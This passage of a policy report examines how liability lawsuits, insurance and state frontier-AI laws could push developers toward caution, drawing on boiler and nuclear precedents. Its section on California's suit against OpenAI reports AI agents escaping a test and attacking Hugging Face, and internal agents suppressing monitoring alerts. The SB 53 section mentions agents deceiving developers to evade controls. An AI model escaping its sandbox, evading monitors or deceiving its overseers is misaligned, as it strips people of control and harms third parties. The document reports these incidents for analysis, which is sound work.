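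The same worry applies to AI companies, most of which are in California. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer has some reason to match its rivals' precautions, but *Dillenbeck* discourages it from promising much in writing. Internal warnings can be more damaging than broken rules. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports claims that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early "despite internal warnings" that the model was manipulative and dangerously inclined to flatter users. A company that reads such a claim might improve its release process, but it might also tell staff to raise concerns by telephone so that there is no written record.

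A company might leave a hazard unfixed after an accident if fixing it could cause the company to lose a lawsuit. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars claimants from using later safety measures to prove that the defendant had been negligent. Claimants may use those measures for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. California has a similar rule.

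This protection covers only what a defendant does after the harm, so it doesn't apply to a framework the company wrote a year earlier and then ignored. Most federal courts have also held that it does not cover steps taken by someone other than the defendant. If Anthropic tightened its controls after an accident at OpenAI, people suing OpenAI could probably cite Anthropic's changes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

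On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit arises mainly from the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

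The state makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a government act against someone who interferes with rights the whole community shares, for example by polluting a river. Neither kind of claim requires the state to prove negligence towards a particular victim.

The deception claim centers on OpenAI's own statements about safety. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) secure enough to keep them from doing damage outside. The state says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with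 its own internal policies". The state can therefore compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's own promises, without having to persuade a judge to invent a standard for testing AI.

The complaint also uses OpenAI's own warnings against it. OpenAI has spoken about the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the argument that it should have foreseen this attack. Bonta also cited two later disclosures, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is unwise.

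The state also attacks OpenAI for saying too little, so publishing less would not have protected the company from this part of the case. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

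Bonta wants an injunction against the practices the state calls unlawful, an order to abate the nuisance, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count each deceptive communication as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per communication. If a judge counted OpenAI's statements the same way, the penalties could be substantial.

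OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He added that it would continue to work with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

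The argument that other laboratories have the same problem may win sympathy, but it is a weak legal defence. The owner of the *T.J. Hooper* could say the same about most of its industry. The argument also doesn't answer the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI described its own tests accurately. The company's better arguments will probably concern exactly what it promised, whether statements about research that customers never saw were likely to mislead them, and whether one attack on one platform, with others like it, amounts to a public nuisance.

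Judges have disagreed a lot about how far public nuisance law extends. California courts held three former lead paint makers liable for promoting the paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers and warned against using nuisance law to regulate products. OpenAI will no doubt argue that California is asking a judge to regulate AI. But California is complaining about what OpenAI did during its own tests rather than about customers' use of a lawful product, so the case is closer to a traditional nuisance.

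OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. Many such cases settle. A settlement could make the measures OpenAI announced after the attack enforceable by a court. Xinhua lists these as more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. New York did much the same to GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, when it made the company's planned trial register an obligation. Under such a settlement, OpenAI would face punishment for contempt of court if it dropped the measures, but its rivals would not be bound by them.

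### What courts have decided so far

Two trial judges considered AI developers' responsibilities in the same week of May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design. She also held that the mother had adequately alleged that the company owed a duty of care, because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot to the public. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial or appeal.

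In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for libel because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. She cited evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. The host's lawyer argued that a prudent company would not have released a system that makes up false statements about people, but the judge refused to find OpenAI at fault merely for operating ChatGPT.

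*Walters* shows that good practice can protect a developer as well as expose its rivals to liability. It also makes it seem less likely that courts will require companies to withhold models. Judges are used to asking whether a company should have added a warning or tested more thoroughly, but asking whether it should have released the product at all is a much bigger step. The judge in *Garcia*, however, was willing to find that the release itself could create a duty of care.

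Neither ruling is binding precedent, because trial judges do not bind one another. A binding rule on the standard of care would have to come from an appeals court, and companies that fear an unfavourable ruling can settle first, as Character Technologies did. Courts will have more opportunities to rule. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes ten counts in that state's case, including two for negligence and two for product liability. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Holding him liable might change executives' behaviour more than fining the company would.

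In the most ambitious case, four nonprofits want a judge to block further development of frontier AI, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three others filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before California's suit. Much of the complaint's opening consists of the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and the nonprofits then write that the defendants "are not wrong".

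Unlike Bonta, these plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which the Unfair Competition Law has required of private parties since 2004. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. But even if the nonprofits qualify, they are asking one state judge to stop an industry in which several of the world's largest companies have invested heavily. A court is much more likely to order better safeguards than a general halt.

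### Liability, regulation and safe harbours

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for relying mainly on liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes holding developers strictly liable for certain harms, meaning they would pay even if they had been careful. Weil thinks negligence is too narrow because courts look for a specific precaution that the developer missed, and nobody yet knows which precautions would make a very capable system safe. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait. It also usually knows more about its model than a regulator does.

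Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. In the November passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, he also says that responsibility should be "apportioned based on fault". He and Weil therefore disagree about when a company should be liable, as well as about whether liability is enough. Weil would make a company pay for a disaster its model caused even if the company had taken reasonable care, while Amodei's approach would not.

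Supporters of safe harbours think both approaches leave companies too uncertain. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the government license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Juries would no longer decide after the fact, and perhaps inconsistently, what a developer should have done. A company might also be franker in its safety documents if it knew that claimants could not use them against it. However, the private bodies could compete for customers by setting easy standards. Ball answers that the government could revoke the licence of a body that performed badly, but by then the developers it had certified might have released dangerous models with legal protection. Under a milder version,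 certification would count as evidence of reasonable care, but claimants could still try to prove otherwise.

Causation is a particular problem for liability. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. The delay in the earlier example cuts the risk of a $100 billion accident by 0.5 percentage points. If the risk falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, the delay would have prevented five out of six such accidents, and the claimant should win. If it falls from 2% to 1.5%, the delay would have prevented only one in four. The expected saving is $500 million either way, so the developer had a duty to delay in both cases, but it may escape liability in the second because the accident would probably have happened anyway.

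Strict liability solves that problem because the claimant has to prove only that the AI system caused the harm, not what a delay would have achieved. Even this can be difficult to prove, since an attacker may hide which model they used, or a developer may argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. That argument is more plausible when the frontier companies are closely matched. A regulator can avoid having to prove causation by punishing a company for skipping a required test, whether or not any harm followed.

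Some kinds of harm also fall outside negligence law. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the income they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage. If a cyberattack closed thousands of shops for a week, many of their owners might be unable to recover their lost income for the same reason.

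A disaster can also cause more damage than a company can pay for. Suppose that the delay would remove the 0.5% risk entirely, but the developer has only $20 billion. It can lose at most $20 billion in damages, so the delay saves it an expected $100 million but costs $300 million. A company that cared only about its own finances would not delay unless it had at least $60 billion to lose. The largest technology companies have that much, but a newer developer may not, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving their case, the delay would save even the richest company an expected $250 million at most, which is less than the delay costs.

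Weil proposes to address this with insurance requirements and punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. When a developer's conduct caused a smaller accident but also risked a catastrophe, the court would add damages for that risk. For example, a company might run a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. If the same conduct had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that led to a lawsuit, punitive damages of $1 billion would make the company's expected payment equal that expected loss.

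Weil's proposal is clever because it would make companies pay for near misses while they were still solvent. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's figure would be 100 times the compensation. American courts would probably need help from legislatures to apply his proposal in full, which would remove the main political advantage of relying on courts.

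Lawsuits are also slow. Santa Clara County first sued the lead-paint makers in 2000, and the case took 19 years to settle. Even a three-year case would outlast several generations of AI models. Regulation can apply before a model is released, and so can a safe harbour if the certifying body checks models in time. A company may still change its behaviour early because it fears a future judgment, but only if it expects to be around to pay and cares about costs that far ahead.

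A court may issue a temporary order within days if a party shows that serious harm is imminent. But to get one against a training run, California would need to know about the run and what the model could do. The state said it had received little from OpenAI beyond public material and redacted documents.

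## Can insurers make restraint a condition of doing business?

Courts usually deal with accidents after they happen, but an insurer must decide beforehand whether to take on the risk. A company that wants cover against lawsuits must answer the insurer's questions and accept its terms. If the company can't do business without that cover, the terms can work much like regulation.

### How an insurer regulates

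*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists several ways insurers can influence customers. They can charge more for a bigger risk, or make the customer pay the first part of any loss. They can inspect the customer's premises, require particular precautions, and refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms. They can also refuse to insure customers who are too risky. Some also campaign for stricter laws, as American car insurers did for airbags.

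Insurance can also make a company less careful, because it expects someone else to pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Cover reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect, and the evidence Trout collects is mixed. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against routine pollution sometimes seems to have led companies to pollute more, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful. A liability insurer can also save money by helping customers escape blame, for example by keeping damaging findings off the record, which does not protect potential victims.

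Insurers can regulate best when losses are frequent enough to price, customers must hold cover, and insurers can see how customers behave. Trout thinks they can sometimes regulate well without frequent losses. Buyers already punish a company whose products keep failing, so insurers may be most useful where accidents are rare and enormous, provided the law makes them cover those accidents and they have enough at stake to study them. Unlike boiler insurers, who had many accidents to learn from, nuclear insurers had almost none.

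### Boiler inspectors

By the end of the nineteenth century, steam boilers exploded hundreds of times a year in the United States. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. By 1869 it had 2,500 boilers in its care, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. When one in Providence was slightly damaged, an inspector went at once to examine the ruptured metal, and Hartford paid for the repair.

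Inspectors who saw thousands of boilers could learn which designs failed. In 1888 the insurer Hartford produced its own specifications, the Hartford Standards, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them the next year, as Brennan records in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. No law required this, but manufacturers presumably found it hard to sell boilers that Hartford would not insure.

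But an owner could still buy a worse boiler and run it uninsured, and inspectors could miss defects. On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts it among the accidents that did most to prove the need for boiler laws. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who found no sign of carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". If so, better inspection would not have prevented the explosion, but stricter rules for building boilers might have.

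Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference". In 1911, ASME appointed a committee to write a national code. Its members included an insurance engineer, William Boehm, along with boiler makers, professors and a steel producer. *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (Operations Engineer, 2014) lists Hartford as an original contributor. The first edition of the code, dated 1914, came out in 1915. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers objected to the code's limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules.

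The code had no legal force until states adopted it, and at first many states had their own standards. One campaigner for uniform laws described a boiler that carried 22 stamps to satisfy them all. Manufacturers who sold across the country had a commercial reason to want uniform standards. In 1919, state inspectors formed a National Board to enforce a single code. Most states now let insurers' inspectors do the legally required checks.

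As with drug testing, a disaster prompted the first law, and existing private practice supplied some of the content of the rules that followed.

### The nuclear operators

In the 1950s, nobody knew how often a nuclear reactor would fail or how much damage a failure would do. Private insurers would not cover a catastrophe, and electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the industry's liability and divides the cost of an accident into layers. The table gives the current amounts for a large reactor, from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

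| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurer of the site where the accident happened |
| Next $15 billion or so | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor |
| Next $750 million or so | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides |

Reactor owners bear all the liability to the public, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defences. Victims therefore get paid faster than in an ordinary lawsuit. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has gone beyond the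 first layer of insurance.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

The second layer gives every owner a financial interest in plants it does not run. But the owners did not start policing one another systematically until the Three Mile Island accident frightened them in 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year on the advice of a presidential panel. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives.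 *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains that utilities can make electricity in other ways, so another accident might have led the country to abandon nuclear power.

INPO sends experts from other companies to review each plant about every two years, and the plant's chief executive hears the results in person. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A decision to withhold an AI system would be close to this, except that the pressure on the nuclear companies came from outside.

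Insurance strengthens that pressure. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders, sells this insurance, and it considers INPO's score for a plant when setting the price. An owner with a poor score can't drop the insurance or switch to another insurer.

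American reactors became much more reliable. In the 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, but by 2010 the average was zero, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. These gains weren't all due to INPO, since the government also tightened its rules after 1979 and a plant that keeps running earns more money. Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent the owner's board a blunt letter the next year, which helped force out the company's top executives.

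AI companies would find this harder to copy. In a presentation on INPO, its former head James Ellis listed conditions that set the nuclear industry apart, including limited competition, almost identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. None of these holds for frontier AI. AI companies do share nuclear operators' fear that one firm's disaster could bring restrictions on them all, but they were still racing one another after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

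### What a discount can buy

Suppose an AI developer wants $1 billion of cover, and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that would use all of it. The insurer's expected payout is $10 million a year (0.01 × $1 billion). This is the pure premium, the price that covers only expected claims. If the developer delayed its next model until its security improved, the chance might fall to 0.6% and the expected payout to $6 million. The insurer could then offer a discount of at most $4 million a year.

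A delay might cost the developer $300 million, so no company would hold back a model to earn that discount. Real premiums also include expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. If they came to twice the pure premium, the discount might reach $8 million, still a trivial amount. A bigger policy wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would have to cover $75 billion for a cut of 0.4 percentage points to be worth $300 million. Trout estimates that no company has been able to buy more than about $20 billion of coverage.

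A condition of cover could have a much larger effect. The insurer might refuse to cover a developer that began training before an inspector had approved its security. The effect would depend on how strongly the developer was required to hold insurance, because it would compare the cost of the delay with the cost of being uninsured. If its biggest customers insisted on insurance and it would lose $1 billion of business without it, waiting would be cheaper. If going uninsured would cost only $50 million, the developer would start training.

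The insurer also needs a reason to require restraint. Its losses stop at the policy limit, so with $1 billion of cover it would bear 1% of a $100 billion disaster. If it charges $20 million and expects to pay out $10 million, it may prefer a reckless customer to no customer. A cautious insurer might lose the business to a less demanding competitor. An insurer is more likely to insist on restraint when a single claim could ruin it, or when the customer can't get cover elsewhere, as with the nuclear mutual.

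### What AI companies could buy in late 2026

Many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks rather than set conditions for covering them. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers were preparing to exclude these risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and the professional policies that cover mistakes in a company's work (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly.

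A few specialists sell the cover that general insurers are removing. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, insures AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes security and reliability. Like Hartford, it combines inspection with insurance. But these policies are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI tools, and have little influence over whether a frontier developer trains a new model.

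Frontier developers can insure only a small part of what they might owe. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. By then the company had raised $60 billion from investors. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry lacked the capacity to cover model developers. He said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers could not afford for one developer's mistake to become "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day.

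Anthropic similarly warned investors in a filing before its stock market debut that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers were able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company had also promised some parties unlimited reimbursement for losses, and its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout expects existing policies to pay for most small AI failures but thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which include some of the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

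Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money, according to Econofact. This may help them pay claims, but it doesn't bring in an outside inspector who could tell them to wait.

Demand for insurance may grow. Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. When Anthropic announced its training delay, Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for carelessness even if they comply with an AI law, so under his proposal an insurer could still face claims over a developer that had complied.

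As of early December 2026, no American law required frontier developers to hold insurance against catastrophes, and no bill to require it had gained prominence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In October, congressional Democrats proposed plans to make AI developers easier to sue and to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

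### Should frontier developers have to insure?

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) makes the most detailed case for compulsory insurance. It proposes that frontier developers alone should be liable for AI catastrophes, whether or not they were careless, up to a fixed limit, and that they should have to insure against that liability. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in compulsory insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

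According to the later paper, if a law required many AI businesses to buy $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require the few companies at the frontier to hold perhaps $2 billion or more of cover against named catastrophes, such as biological attacks, and would not let them use captives.

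Trout thinks even the largest frontier companies, which could afford $20 billion in damages, take too little care because they are racing for market share, each has too little incentive to pay for safety research that would also help its rivals, and their founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer facing a $2 billion claim would have less reason to be so optimistic.

Ideally, the developers would form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. It would do the work of both INPO and the nuclear insurer.

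Cover would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover, and that few would offer much more than $500 million. By comparison, the owner of a single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of liability cover, or 0.22%. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost an AI developer $200 million a year. If the insurer cut the premium by two-fifths for a developer that held back a model, in line with the fall in risk in the earlier example, the developer would save $80 million. This is a serious sum but well short of $300 million, so the insurer would have to rely on conditions.

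Many people doubt that such losses are insurable. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying the nuclear layers, with the government paying for losses above what the industry can bear and getting something in return. But the nuclear industry spreads its $15 billion second layer over 95 reactors, while five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each, possibly just after a disaster that had hurt them all. Taxpayers would probably have to take on a larger share. A release of radiation is also fairly easy to recognise, whereas insurers and developers might argue over what counts as an "AI incident", as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns.

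Insurance also creates moral hazard, which an insurer can limit by making developers pay part of each loss and by refusing claims from those that broke the policy's conditions. A legal cap on liability is harder to defend. Trout argues that a high enough cap would do little harm, because liability beyond a certain point would not make companies take more precautions anyway. That may be true of locks and monitoring software. But holding back a model is so expensive that it makes financial sense mainly as a way to avoid enormous losses, and under a cap the company would not have to pay for those in full. Compulsory insurance without a cap would preserve more of the incentive to wait.

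The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, given how much trouble they have had with cyberattacks. Trout concedes that pricing would be crude but replies that a government agency would be just as ignorant. Insurers could charge according to how widely a developer deployed its models, which would at least discourage reckless expansion. They could also demand known precautions, as cyber insurers did when they required customers to use more than a password to log in.

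Cyber insurers also withstood the 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost them about $3 billion. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. But most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, so this record does not show that insurers could price a disaster they had to cover in full.

An insurer can require a developer to pass a security inspection before it starts training, even without an exact probability. But the insurer needs access to information inside the company, and Anthropic would not let METR publish most of the evidence METR found most informative. An insurance contract could give inspectors a right of entry and keep their findings confidential. Inspections would be more difficult for a mutual because its owners would be rivals. Nuclear operators could send engineers into each other's plants, but AI companies would probably insist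 on inspectors who worked for none of them and told the mutual only whether a developer had met the condition.

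## What have AI laws taken from companies' own safety policies?

American states that regulate frontier AI have mostly let developers write the safety rules they must follow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to publish its own safety framework and comply with it, and the state can punish developers that don't. New York and Illinois have copied this approach, and the European Union has a stricter version.

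### How SB 53 turns a policy into a duty

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally.

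The act does not specify the thresholds or safeguards. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but said that not all of them reported enough.

The law adds a duty to "write, implement, [and] comply with" the framework. A company that ignored its own policy in 2025 risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for deception. Since January 2026, a large developer that did so has also risked a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Smaller companies with frontier models have some duties under the law, but no stated penalty for neglecting them.

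SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Companies can't retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act.

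Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

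SB 53 does not require a company to withhold a model. A developer that finds a serious danger may release the model anyway if its framework allows this and it describes the risk honestly. If the framework promises to hold such a model back, releasing it breaks the law, but the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the act treats as large. A developer facing a delay that would cost $300 million would save money by releasing the model even if a court found 100 violations.

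A promise also binds the company only while it stays in the framework. Under SB 53, a developer can make a material change to its framework without official approval, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published an explanation when it withdrew its promise to pause, so the withdrawal would have satisfied SB 53 even if the promise had been part of a framework the act covered.

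### What lawmakers gave up

California had considered a much stronger law, the 2024 bill SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training a model, including a way to shut the whole system down, and would have had to hire outside auditors. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. The attorney general could also have sought a court order to stop a violation.

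Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he commissioned the expert report that SB 53 is based on.

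SB 53's sponsors also weakened it before it passed. By September 2025 they had removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, but several technology trade groups still opposed it or wanted further changes.

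*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills, the EU's rules and voluntary commitments up to June 2026. It describes the same pattern elsewhere. The most demanding state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. After SB 53 passed, bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it, which CSIS suggests was a "lock-in effect". Company policies and laws also influenced each other, partly because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners advised on all of them.

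California required every large AI developer to produce the kind of document that careful developers already published, but let each company set the standard in it. Drug law adopted more of the substance of existing practice, since it required controlled trials and had the FDA judge the results.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than California's SB 53. An earlier version would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, according to CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. A first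 violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and a later one $3 million, down from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. The act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules and add reporting requirements. California's legislators considered letting the attorney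 general adjust who was covered, but dropped the idea.

No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Nothing in the act lets the office reject it because a model is dangerous, as a licensing authority might.

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reported that both chambers had approved it almost unanimously. The law includes the audits that California had dropped. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first. Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General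 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, would see unredacted documents, and would report any material departures from the rules. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

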